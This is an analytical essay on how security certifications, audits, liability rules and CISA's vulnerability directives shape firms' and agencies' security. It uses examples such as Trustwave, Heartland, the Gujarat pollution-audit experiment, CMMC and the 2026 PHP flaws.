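The firm under assessment usually chooses and pays the assessor. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor earns $40,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five more years. If failing the client creates a 50% chance of losing its business, the expected loss is $100,000. If wrongly passing the client creates a 2% chance of a breach for which the client blames the assessor, and the contract limits damages to one year's fee, the expected loss is $800. Damage to the assessor's reputation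 would narrow the gap, but only if other clients want a strict assessor.

The record of Trustwave, which certified both Target and Heartland, fits this account. A Star Tribune investigation, *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014), found at least six companies besides Target that were breached after a clean review from Trustwave. The card processor RBS WorldPay passed its review in July 2008. About three months later, criminals hacked it and took more than $9.4 million from cash machines in 12 hours.

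Heartland passed in April 2008, when the thieves were already in its corporate network. Its chief executive, Robert Carr, told the newspaper that the report was full of "glaring errors" and that the assessors had overlooked an entire data centre. Carr had an interest in blaming the assessor, but he also said that a proper assessment would probably not have stopped the theft.

A former Trustwave assessor, who spoke anonymously, said he completed about one assessment a week. An employee earning $100,000 a year could make another $30,000 to $50,000 by producing as many reports as possible. Other industry veterans said Trustwave sold cheap audits to help it sell those clients more lucrative security services. Trustwave declined to comment.

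Trustwave had carried out thousands of audits, so seven breached clients do not prove that it was worse than its rivals. If 5,000 well-audited firms each had a 0.2% chance of a breach in the following months, ten would be breached on average. A fair comparison would need the breach rates of other assessors' clients, but Visa and Mastercard keep the list of merchants and their assessors secret.

Lax certification can also attract untrustworthy applicants. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2009) found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of privacy and trust seals, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. A dubious site gains more from a seal than a site that visitors already trust, so it has more reason to apply if the issuer checks little. This applies less to PCI DSS, which merchants must comply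 with to take cards.

It applies better to SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm examines the controls that a service company uses to protect customers' data. No general law requires these reports, but many large customers will not buy without one. Dozens of companies now sell software to help prepare for them, and the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* (2026) criticised some of these vendors' aggressive and sometimes questionable advertising.

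Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, was one of the companies selling such software. It promised certification in days instead of weeks or months and said in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* (2026). In March, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company invented evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without checking.

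The accusation drew on a leak of hundreds of confidential draft reports. *The Delve Scandal* (Captain Compliance, 2026) reports that, by DeepDelver's count, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports shared the same text. Delve's chief executive told customers that they were compliant and that no outside party had gained access to sensitive data. SOC 2 reports contain much standard wording, so shared text does not prove fraud. The more serious allegation is that the conclusions did not come from the auditors. If that is true, buyers who relied on the reports had no independent evidence about their vendors.

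### Changing who pays: the Gujarat experiment

These cases cannot show that the method of payment causes leniency, because lenient assessors may differ from strict ones in other ways. The best evidence comes from pollution audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired and paid their own auditors. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

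The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new arrangement with four parts:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

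At that rate of checking, an auditor who falsified readings at ten plants would have had about an 11% chance of escaping every check (0.8¹⁰).

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old arrangement, without telling the auditors.

| Measure | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
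| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| How far audits overstated compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, while back-checks showed that 59% exceeded it. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

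The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for these plants, which gave them good reason to cut. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had lost their water or electricity for breaking the rules.

### How far the result transfers to security

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, and they argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings. A security regime that copied only the random assignment might gain much less.

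The incentive problem is the same in security, but the measurements are often harder to repeat. While two teams with the same instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney, competent security assessors may honestly disagree about whether a login server is in scope for an assessment. Paying them more when they agree could encourage them to give the conventional answer. Networks also change quickly, so a back-check ten days later might examine a noticeably different system.

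The remote scans that small merchants buy are the best candidate for a similar reform. The card brands could assign scanning companies at random, pay them from pooled fees and have a second company repeat a fifth of the scans. They could also mix insecure test shops, like the one Rahaman, Wang and Yao built, with the real ones without telling the scanning companies.

Back-checks of on-site audits could focus on facts a second team can test, such as whether a computer outside the payment network can reach the tills, as a deli scale could at Target. Even honest assessors would still apply a flawed standard as written, so the card brands would also need a way for assessors to report the flaws they find.

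## Penalties, liability and safe harbours

Even an accurate assessment changes little if, as at the imaginary clinic, the fine for failing it is less than the cost of fixing the problem. Besides fines, governments and the card industry have tried billing firms for the losses a breach causes, moving liability onto whoever lacks a particular protection, suing firms that misreport their security, and shielding firms that follow a recognised standard.

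### What Heartland paid after its breach

Heartland held a valid PCI DSS certificate when thieves got in through its old web form, but still had to pay for the damage. *Heartland's annual report to SEC reveals more investigations* (2009) quotes the company as saying that Visa could recover the card issuers' fraud losses and expenses from the banks that sponsored Heartland, and that those banks could recover the money from Heartland.

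Electronic Payments International listed the resulting settlements.

| Settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Visa | Up to $60 million |
| MasterCard | $41.4 million |
| Discover | $5 million |
| American Express | $3.6 million |
| Cardholders' class action | $2.4 million |

Heartland Payment Systems' settlements with the four card brands came to about $110 million. Legal fees added more than $26 million, according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group. Insurers had repaid Heartland about $30 million by mid-2010. Heartland's *2010 Annual Report* shows a net loss of $51.8 million for 2009. Without the costs of the breach, the company would have reported a profit of $29.3 million.

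These bills were much larger than the fines. Visa (2010) credited the fines it had already collected from Heartland's banks towards the $60 million, and Heartland funded the other $59.22 million. The fines therefore came to about $780,000, or about 1.3% of what Heartland paid. MasterCard fined the banks more heavily. ITPro reported that MasterCard's fine made up over half of Heartland's first $12.6 million in breach costs, and that MasterCard had imposed it because Heartland allegedly failed to act on signs of an intrusion.

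A firm can avoid a fine for a failed audit by finding a lenient assessor, but its bill after a breach depends mainly on what the thieves took. A merchant fined $100,000 a month, the highest PCI fine that Park and Hastings cite, would take almost 92 years to owe $110 million. The larger bill for a breach also gives firms a reason to do security work that no certificate covers. A security executive quoted by Prince (2010), in *Heartland Agrees to $60M Settlement with Visa over Breach*, pointed out that if the theft had been detected sooner, far fewer cards could have been exposed and the bill could have been much smaller.

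Such charges still have weaknesses. The thieves may have exposed more than 100 million card numbers. If so, the settlements paid at most about $1.10 per card, which is probably less than a bank spends to replace one. Heartland could absorb the loss and returned to profit in 2010, but a small shop might go bankrupt before paying. Firms may also not expect a breach, as the National Academies warned. Heartland began campaigning for end-to-end encryption of card data across the industry only after its own breach.

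### Making the side without chips pay

A magnetic stripe holds the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a copied code is useless for the next one. The US card brands wanted banks to issue chip cards and shops to install terminals that could read them, but neither side gained much by moving first. Banks usually bore the cost of counterfeit cards used in shops, so a shop that bought a terminal mostly saved the banks money.

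From 1 October 2015 the brands changed who paid for a counterfeit card used in a shop.

| | Shop can read chips | Shop cannot read chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank issued a chip card** | Bank pays | Shop's side pays |
| **Bank issued only a stripe card** | Bank pays | Bank pays |

Suppose a shop receives $2,000 in counterfeit card payments a year and a chip terminal costs $600. Before the liability shift, banks bore those losses, so the terminal would have saved the shop nothing. After the shift, it would pay for itself within four months if the banks had issued chip cards. Banks had a reason to issue them, because doing so moved their losses to shops that had not upgraded. Nobody had to inspect the shops, because the payment record shows whether a terminal read a chip.

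Visa's figures show how quickly merchants responded.

| Time of report | US merchant locations accepting chips | Share of storefronts | Fall in counterfeit fraud at upgraded merchants |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 392,000 | | |
| September 2016 | More than 1.6 million | 36% | 54% in a year |
| February 2018 | More than 2.7 million | Nearly 60% | 70% since December 2015 |
| Mid-2019 | More than 3.5 million | About 75% | 87% |

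Figures from Visa (2016), Dark Reading's *Visa* (2018), PYMNTS and Visa (2019) imply that only about 9% of storefronts accepted chip cards when the liability rule changed, although Visa had been promoting the switch since 2011. The number of merchants that accepted them then quadrupled within a year. This timing is good evidence that the new liability did more than the years of encouragement to persuade shops to buy terminals.

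The fraud figures are less conclusive because they cover merchants that had upgraded, and counterfeiters could take their cards to shops that had not. Petrol stations had until October 2020 to upgrade their pumps, and the card brands later extended that deadline to 2021. Visa's *Time to Upgrade to EMV® at the Pump* warned that fraud at petrol stations was rising. Some of that rise was probably fraud that chips had displaced from other shops.

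Thieves also moved online, where they could use a stolen card number without the card. The Federal Reserve's payments study estimated that fraud on in-person card payments fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote payments rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud grew by about $400 million. Online shopping was growing anyway, so chips did not cause all of the increase in remote fraud. Liability works best when the firm that pays for the loss can buy something that prevents it. Online merchants already bore most of the cost of remote fraud, but they had no protection as cheap and effective as a chip terminal.

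### Self-reported security at defence contractors

The Pentagon cannot easily bill a contractor for the harm caused by a stolen weapons design. When a foreign government copies a design, there are no fraudulent charges to add up, as there are with stolen card data, and the harm may appear years later on a battlefield, if at all. The Pentagon has instead relied on contractors' promises to protect the data.

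Contractors that handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, must meet 110 security requirements in NIST's Special Publication 800-171. Until recently they mostly vouched for their own compliance. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) drew on five audits of 29 contractors. Four of the audits found contractors that did not enforce strong passwords or a second proof of identity, and four found contractors that were slow to find or fix vulnerabilities. In all five, officials had no process for verifying what contractors told them.

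One of those audits covered ten research contractors, and all ten had broken the rules. The DoD Office of Inspector General reported that four had left unused accounts open and two had not encrypted their workstations' hard drives. The 29 contractors were not a random sample of the roughly 200,000 companies that supply the Pentagon, so the rest may have a different failure rate. But auditors should not have found basic failures so consistently if self-reporting had worked.

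The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in response. CMMC adds few new requirements for most firms and mainly checks that they meet the existing ones. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels. Firms with only basic contract information assess themselves against 15 requirements every year. Firms with controlled information must meet all 110 requirements, and an outside assessor must check most of these firms every three years. Firms with the most critical information must meet 24 more, and government staff assess them.

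| Phase | Planned start | Main change | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessments become a condition of contracts | In force |
| II | 10 November 2026 | Outside assessments at Level 2 | Suspended |
| III | 10 November 2027 | Government assessments at Level 3 | Suspended |
| IV | 10 November 2028 | CMMC applies to all covered contracts | Suspended |

The Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called, suspended Phase II on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to start. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) cited "prohibitive compliance costs" that it said were driving innovative companies away. Some contracting offices had already begun to require outside assessments and had to remove that requirement from open solicitations. Contractors must still assess themselves, and the government will check a selection of them.

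People arguing over the cost of CMMC often confuse the cost of the assessment with the cost of the security being assessed. According to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, the Pentagon estimated that a first outside assessment would cost a small firm about $102,000, of which about $31,000 would go to the assessor. The Small Business Administration put the total at up to $594,000, but this includes the security itself, which the rules had required since 2017. A firm that can't afford CMMC because it must now buy that security was probably not complying before.

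The shortage of assessors was a more serious problem. The Pentagon expected 35% of its suppliers to need an outside assessment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). That would be about 70,000 companies. By late 2025 there were 92 approved assessment firms, so each would have had to complete about 250 assessments a year, and assessments done at that pace were unlikely to be careful. A 2025 audit described in *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks* also found that these firms were poorly vetted. The Pentagon could have issued waivers to suppliers that could not find an assessor, but GAO warned that frequent waivers would undermine the programme's purpose.

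Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave another reason for reform in September. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. She wanted continuous checks instead of assessments at a single point in time, and complained that CMMC ignored the machinery on production lines. These are fair criticisms of a three-year certificate, and they apply at least as strongly to the self-assessments that remain. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), who previously held Davies's job, opposed loosening the standard.

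The Pentagon's reform task force has since outlined several options, including clearer marking of sensitive data, credit for work done under other standards and a narrower restart of Phase II. None had official approval by 30 October, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*.

### Suing over false scores

With outside assessments on hold, the main threat to a dishonest contractor is the False Claims Act. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to the government is liable for three times the damage, plus a penalty for each claim of up to $27,018 in 2023. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, so an employee who knows that the company's score is false has a reason to report it. In 2021 the Justice Department began a programme to use the Act against contractors that misstate their cybersecurity.

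Contractors score themselves against the 110 requirements on a scale from −203 to 110. MORSE Corp, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported 104 in January 2021. Its consultant told it in July 2022 that the correct score was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSE did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It settled for $4.6 million in 2025. Georgia Tech's research arm settled for $875,000 the same year, after the government alleged that it had reported a score of 98 for an imaginary computer system.

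Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* notes that firms are liable for the false statement even if no breach happens. The government can therefore act before data is lost, but making liability depend on a false statement also limits what the Act can achieve. A contractor that honestly reported a score of −142 would have committed no fraud, however easy it was to break into. It might lose contracts, but only if the officials awarding them read the score.

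The threat may also be too small for some firms. If security costs $594,000 and lying about it leads to a $4.6 million settlement, a firm that cares only about money will comply when it thinks its chance of being caught is above 13%. With a settlement of $875,000, the chance would have to exceed 68%. Legal fees and lost contracts lower these thresholds. Even so, by October 2023 the inspector general had supported investigations of only five contractors under the programme.

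A firm cannot protect itself by refusing to check its own compliance, because the Act counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge. Lawyers expect the pause to increase these risks. Ramish and Prince argue in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (2026) that contractors' own statements will now face closer scrutiny. Skadden's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) advises clients to pay more attention to the accuracy of their scores.

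### Safe harbours for firms that follow a standard

Several US states reward firms for good security instead of threatening them with penalties. Ohio's Data Protection Act, passed in 2018, gives a firm a defence against lawsuits alleging that its poor security caused a data breach. The firm must show that it had a written cybersecurity programme, followed it, and reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Compliance with PCI DSS counts only in combination with another framework. The law allows for a firm's size and resources, and gives it a year to adapt when a framework changes. Participation is voluntary, and the defence does not cover claims for breach of contract.

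Connecticut protects firms only from punitive damages, which courts add to punish a defendant. Texas offers similar protection to businesses with fewer than 250 employees and sets lighter requirements for the smallest ones.

Supporters argue that these laws reward investment that firms would otherwise skip, while critics argue that they reward paperwork. Either side can be right, depending on what a court accepts as proof. Suppose a firm has a 4% chance of a breach each year, and a breach would cost it $2 million in lawsuits. A working security programme would cut that chance to 2% and cost $50,000 a year. For $10,000 a year, a consultant could write impressive policies that nobody follows. The table gives the firm's expected yearly cost, including the programme.

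| | No safe harbour | Court tests whether the programme works | Court accepts documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Documents only | $90,000 | $90,000 | **$10,000** |
| Working programme | $90,000 | **$50,000** | $50,000 |

Without a safe harbour, the firm's cheapest choice is to do nothing, which leaves the risk of a breach at 4%. A safe harbour with a demanding court makes a working security programme the cheapest choice, and that programme halves the risk. If the court accepts documents alone as proof of compliance, the firm buys only the documents. The risk then stays at 4%, and victims can no longer recover their losses.

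Ohio's wording favours close review by the courts, since a firm must comply with its programme as well as write it. A lawsuit also tests the evidence better than many audits do, because the victims' lawyers can demand internal records and gain by finding failures. But few, if any, published decisions have settled how closely Ohio courts will look, so a firm choosing between the two programmes has to guess how strict they will be.

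Utah's 2021 law deals with cases like Target's missed alerts. A firm loses the defence if it knew of a threat, did not act within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. So that firms are not discouraged from looking for weaknesses, the problem Coglianese and Lazer described, the law does not treat a risk assessment as notice of a threat. However, this could also protect a firm that found a serious vulnerability in an assessment and did not fix it.

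### Matching the consequence to the loss

The chip rule gave firms the clearest reason to prevent losses, because shops paid for actual fraud and could stop it cheaply. Heartland's bill also resulted from actual losses, but firms may ignore the threat of such a bill until a breach happens. A safe harbour weakens that threat, so it improves security only if firms must do more security work to qualify than they would have done otherwise.

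CMMC certification gives a defence contractor a reason to satisfy an assessor, and the False Claims Act gives it a reason to tell the truth, but neither makes it pay for a stolen design. The two would work better together, because an outside assessment can expose a false score before a whistleblower does, and the threat of a lawsuit continues during the three years between assessments. For now, contractors can be sued but are not yet routinely assessed by outsiders.

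## Short lists of urgent fixes: CISA's directives and the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue

Since 2015 the Department of Homeland Security has ordered federal agencies to fix specific problems by specific dates. The orders take the place of fines from card brands and bills for fraud losses, which agencies don't face when they leave a vulnerability open. The best-known order covers only vulnerabilities that attackers have already used.

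### What a binding operational directive is

CISA's 2021 directive *BOD 22-01* describes a binding operational directive as a compulsory instruction to executive-branch agencies to protect federal information and systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue these directives, and CISA, an agency within the department, manages them. They also cover systems that contractors run for agencies, but not national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. Private firms and state governments may follow them voluntarily.

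CISA does some of the checking itself. Its Cyber Hygiene service scans agencies' systems from the internet, much as an attacker would, and sends out weekly reports. An agency cannot improve its results by writing a better document. But an outside scan misses vulnerabilities visible only from inside the network or with a password. CISA depends on monitoring tools inside each agency to find those, and the tools send their data to the federal dashboard.

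The early directives mostly required measures that CISA could verify in this way. The first, in 2015, gave agencies 30 days to fix critical vulnerabilities that the scans had found. BOD 18-01, in 2017, required encrypted connections to public websites and a safeguard that helps mail servers reject messages forged in an agency's name. In 2019, BOD 19-02 replaced the 2015 directive and allowed 15 days for critical vulnerabilities and 30 for those rated high.

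### Why a short list

By the time CISA issued BOD 22-01 in November 2021, severity ratings had become a poor way to choose what to fix first. The national database held more than 160,000 vulnerabilities, and attackers were publicly known to have exploited less than 4% of them. Many vulnerabilities rated critical had been exploited only in a laboratory. Attackers also combined several less severe flaws, using one to get in and the next to gain more control. The State Department's iPost would have given a flaw rated 4 almost no weight even while attackers were using it.

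Suppose an agency has 1,000 open vulnerabilities, attackers use 40 of them, and staff can fix 100 a month. If staff choose at random, they will fix about four of the 40 in the first month. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) found that nearly 60% of exploited vulnerabilities in one large sample were rated critical, compared with 30% of the rest. At those rates, the agency would have 312 critical vulnerabilities, including 24 that attackers use. If staff started with the critical ones, they would fix about eight of those 24 in the first month. With a list of the 40, they could fix all of them in that month and still have time for 60 others.

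BOD 22-01 created such a list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA adds a vulnerability if it has an identifier in the public numbering system, reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy, such as a patch. CISA aims to update the catalogue within 24 hours of getting the evidence. By comparison, the payment card industry took years to require checks on payment-page scripts.

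Agencies had six months to fix vulnerabilities with identifiers from before 2021 and two weeks for newer ones, although CISA could change these deadlines. From early 2022 it mostly allowed three weeks. An agency that could not install a patch in time had to take the affected machine off its network, and CISA granted no waivers. In 2014, OPM's inspector general had suggested the much harsher step of shutting down a whole system.

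### What happened to the listed vulnerabilities

Edwards works for Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security from outside by scanning the internet. The study covered more than a million organisations. Bitsight could detect about a fifth of the vulnerabilities in the catalogue, nearly all of them on internet-facing machines. Of the organisations studied, 35% had at least one of these detectable vulnerabilities at some point in 2023.

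Edwards estimated how long vulnerabilities stayed open using survival analysis, a method from medical research, because it could include those that nobody had yet fixed. Leaving them out would have made repairs look faster than they were. Organisations took an estimated median of 174 days to fix a listed vulnerability and 621 days to fix any other.

Both times are far longer than CISA's deadlines, and organisations met the deadline for only 40% of the listed vulnerabilities. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because Bitsight learned to detect some vulnerabilities only after their deadlines had passed and so missed the organisations that had fixed them on time.

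Verizon's more recent median of 43 days is much shorter than Bitsight's 174, but the two companies observed different organisations by different methods, so we can't conclude from these figures that patching sped up. According to Tenable, which sells scanning software, Verizon's 2026 report also found that organisations fully fixed a smaller share of vulnerabilities in 2025 than the year before, when they fixed 38%.

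### Did the catalogue cause the faster repairs?

The gap between 174 and 621 days may be due more to severity than to the list, since listed vulnerabilities tend to be more severe and organisations hurry to fix severe ones whether or not they are listed. Edwards therefore compared vulnerabilities with the same severity rating.

| Severity | How much faster organisations fixed listed vulnerabilities |
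|---|---|
| All ratings together | 3.6 times |
| Critical | 2.6 times |
| High | 1.8 times |
| Medium | Almost no difference |

Severity explains only part of the gap. The attacks themselves could explain the rest, because a vulnerability enters the catalogue when attackers use it, and the same attacks lead to news stories and warnings from the software's maker. Within the catalogue, organisations fixed vulnerabilities used in ransomware attacks 2.5 times faster than the others. CISA did not publish its ransomware label until October 2023, so something other than the label probably caused much of that difference. Organisations also fixed medium-rated vulnerabilities no faster when they were listed, which is evidence against a large effect from listing alone.

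A better test compares federal agencies with other organisations on the same listed vulnerabilities. Everyone can read the catalogue and the news, but only the agencies have to meet the deadlines. Edwards found that agencies fixed 63% more of the vulnerabilities on time, a difference of about 15 percentage points on average. For critical vulnerabilities with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations fixed 34.2%.

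Many agencies are large, and larger organisations in the study fixed listed vulnerabilities faster. Agencies also receive monitoring tools from the Department of Homeland Security. To separate the directive's effect from these differences, researchers could make the same comparison for vulnerabilities outside the catalogue. Suppose, with invented figures, that agencies fix 40% of listed vulnerabilities within three weeks and other organisations fix 25%, a gap of 15 percentage points. If agencies fix 20% of equally severe unlisted vulnerabilities in that time and others fix 15%, five of those 15 points reflect the agencies' general speed. The remaining ten can be attributed to the directive.

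The comparison could also understate the catalogue's effect, because some private firms choose to follow it, which narrows the gap. On balance, the directive probably made agencies repair flaws faster, but by much less than the headline figures. Scans also cannot show whether faster repairs reduced losses.

### Binding orders without penalties

Agencies outperformed other organisations even though, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* points out, BOD 22-01 did not penalise missed deadlines. Agencies did have to report their progress, and CISA sent a yearly status report to the heads of Homeland Security and OMB and to the National Cyber Director, so an agency that fell behind could expect its superiors to find out.

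That pressure has worked less well for a newer directive, BOD 25-01, which in December 2024 required agencies to adopt a set of secure settings for cloud services by June 2025. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that 88 of 102 agencies missed the deadline and 78 still had not complied by February 2026. The department's inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the authority to make agencies carry out its directives fully and on time.

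An agency counted as non-compliant if it lacked even one mandatory setting, so this measure is as strict as Verizon's count of merchants with every control in place. It does not show how many settings the typical agency lacked, but some of the missing ones were serious, including a second proof of identity.

The catalogue is easier to check than a long list of settings because each entry describes one job with one deadline, and officials can see whether it is finished. CISA also replaced many one-off orders with the catalogue. TechRadar's *10 emergency directives retired as CISA declares them redundant* reports that the agency withdrew ten earlier emergency directives.

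### Four questions and five deadlines

BOD 22-01's deadlines depended little on where a vulnerable machine was. A listed flaw normally had the same deadline on an isolated test computer as on a public website. The directive set no deadline for unlisted flaws, even easily attacked ones on a public website, though BOD 19-02 covered severe flaws that CISA's scans detected.

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued BOD 26-04, which revoked BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01, according to Synack's *BOD 26-04 Makes Exploitability the Priority Signal*. CISA kept the catalogue but made a listing one of four factors that set the deadline for fixing a vulnerability. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) warns that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks.

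For each vulnerability on each machine, an agency now has to answer four questions:

1. **Is the machine publicly exposed?** It is if untrusted people can reach it over a public network such as the internet, wherever it physically stands.
2. **Is the vulnerability in the catalogue?**
3. **Can attackers automate the whole attack?** They must be able to find targets, prepare the attack, deliver it and break in, all without doing any step by hand.
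4. **How much control does the attacker gain?** Total control means being able to make the software do anything, or to read everything on the system. Anything less is partial.

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide for people applying the directive, sets out all 16 combinations.

| Publicly exposed? | Can attackers automate it? | Attacker's control | Deadline if listed | Deadline if not listed |
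|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus intrusion check | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus intrusion check | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus intrusion check | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

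Every listed vulnerability now has a deadline of 14 days or less. The largest change is in the fifth row, where listing cuts the agency's deadline from 60 days to three if attackers can automate an attack that gives them total control of an internal machine. IANS's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) notes that these are calendar days, so a Friday listing can mean working through the weekend.

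The directive also lets staff delay low-risk fixes. They can leave an unlisted flaw on an internal machine until the next major upgrade if attackers cannot automate its use. Without such a rule, the three-day deadlines would have added urgent fixes to an already full workload.

The intrusion check, which CISA calls forensic triage, addresses a gap in the earlier directive. Suppose an attacker breaks into a server on Monday and creates an administrator account, and the agency installs the patch on Wednesday. The agency has met its deadline, but the attacker can still log in with the new account. BOD 26-04 requires staff to look for signs of such an intrusion as well as install the patch.

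Restarting a machine to install a patch can erase evidence from its memory, so the order of work matters. CISA's recommended timetable, summarised in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, starts when the vulnerability enters the catalogue. Staff should decide within two hours whether a check is necessary, then save the contents of memory and install the patch within 24 hours. Analysis follows on the second day and a written report on the third. IANS complains that the directive itself is vague about what counts as forensic triage, so one agency might search its logs for a few known warning signs while another conducts a full investigation.

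### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language most websites use, show how the table works. They let a stranger run commands on a web server over the internet without a password.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2024 | Researchers find the flaws, but PHP's maintainers consider them unusable in practice and issue no patch |
| Earlier in 2026 | The security firm Calif, helped by an AI model, finds a way to use them |
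| 21 October | CISA urges everyone to install new patches but has seen no attacks |
| 26 October | CISA adds both flaws to the catalogue |
| 29 October | Deadline for federal agencies |

The early history comes from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *美国CISA确认黑客已利用PHP高危漏洞进行攻击* (2026), and CISA's first warning from gHale (2026), in *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*.

BOD 26-04's timelines were not yet compulsory in October, but an agency could have used them as a guide. The flaws give an attacker total control, and a public web server is exposed by definition. The remaining question was whether an attack could be automated, which was hard to answer at first because experts doubted that anyone had a working attack.

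| Server running PHP | Before 26 October | After 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Public, attack not automatable | 14 days | 3 days, plus intrusion check |
| Public, attack automatable | 3 days | 3 days, plus intrusion check |
| Internal, attack not automatable | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| Internal, attack automatable | 60 days | 3 days, plus intrusion check |

Once CISA listed the flaws, the deadline for fixing them on public servers no longer depended on the uncertain answer. CISA's actual deadline was also three days.

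A listing does not necessarily mean that anyone has broken in. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who called CISA's decision "by far the highest quality confirmation" of attacks. But *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation and would not say whether it had seen successful or failed ones. Security companies had recorded thousands of failed attempts. Counting them is sensible in a warning system, because waiting for a confirmed success would mean waiting for a victim. However, the number of entries in the catalogue therefore does not show how many vulnerabilities led to break-ins.

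### Can agencies meet a three-day deadline?

Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to start working to the new deadlines, so there are no compliance figures yet. But CISA had set deadlines this short before. When BOD 26-04 came out, the security company runZero counted 31 entries in the catalogue with three-day deadlines.

The PHP case gives a rough idea of how fast organisations can move in an emergency. Greig cites Censys, a company that scans the internet, which found that more than 10 million of 42 million public PHP services had been patched since 21 October. That is about 24% in six days, which is quick compared with Bitsight's median of 174 days. But most of those services belong to organisations that CISA cannot command, and Greig says it was unclear how many federal systems used PHP. Some owners also took their websites offline instead of patching them, which protects the data but does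 not count as a patch.

Bitsight found that agencies fixed only 53.6% of critical vulnerabilities when they had a week, so many will probably miss a three-day deadline. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". But the State Department's quick response to Operation Aurora in 2010 suggests that a department with central control over its machines can come close to this speed, at least for one flaw at a time.

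Agencies will also need answers to the four questions before they know which deadline applies. CISA publishes its own ratings for automation and control, but Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* reports that they covered only 45.8% of vulnerabilities in June 2026. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, benefits from publicizing this gap because it sells ratings that fill it. Still, under a three-day deadline, an agency that spends two days working out the rating has one day left for the repair.

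CISA cannot determine whether an agency's server is exposed to the internet, because that depends on the agency's own network. Taking a server off the internet reduces the danger and gives the agency a later deadline, but merely labelling it as internal gives the agency the same extra time without protecting anything. For a flaw that is not in the catalogue but that attackers can exploit automatically to gain total control, the wrong label extends the deadline from three days to 60.

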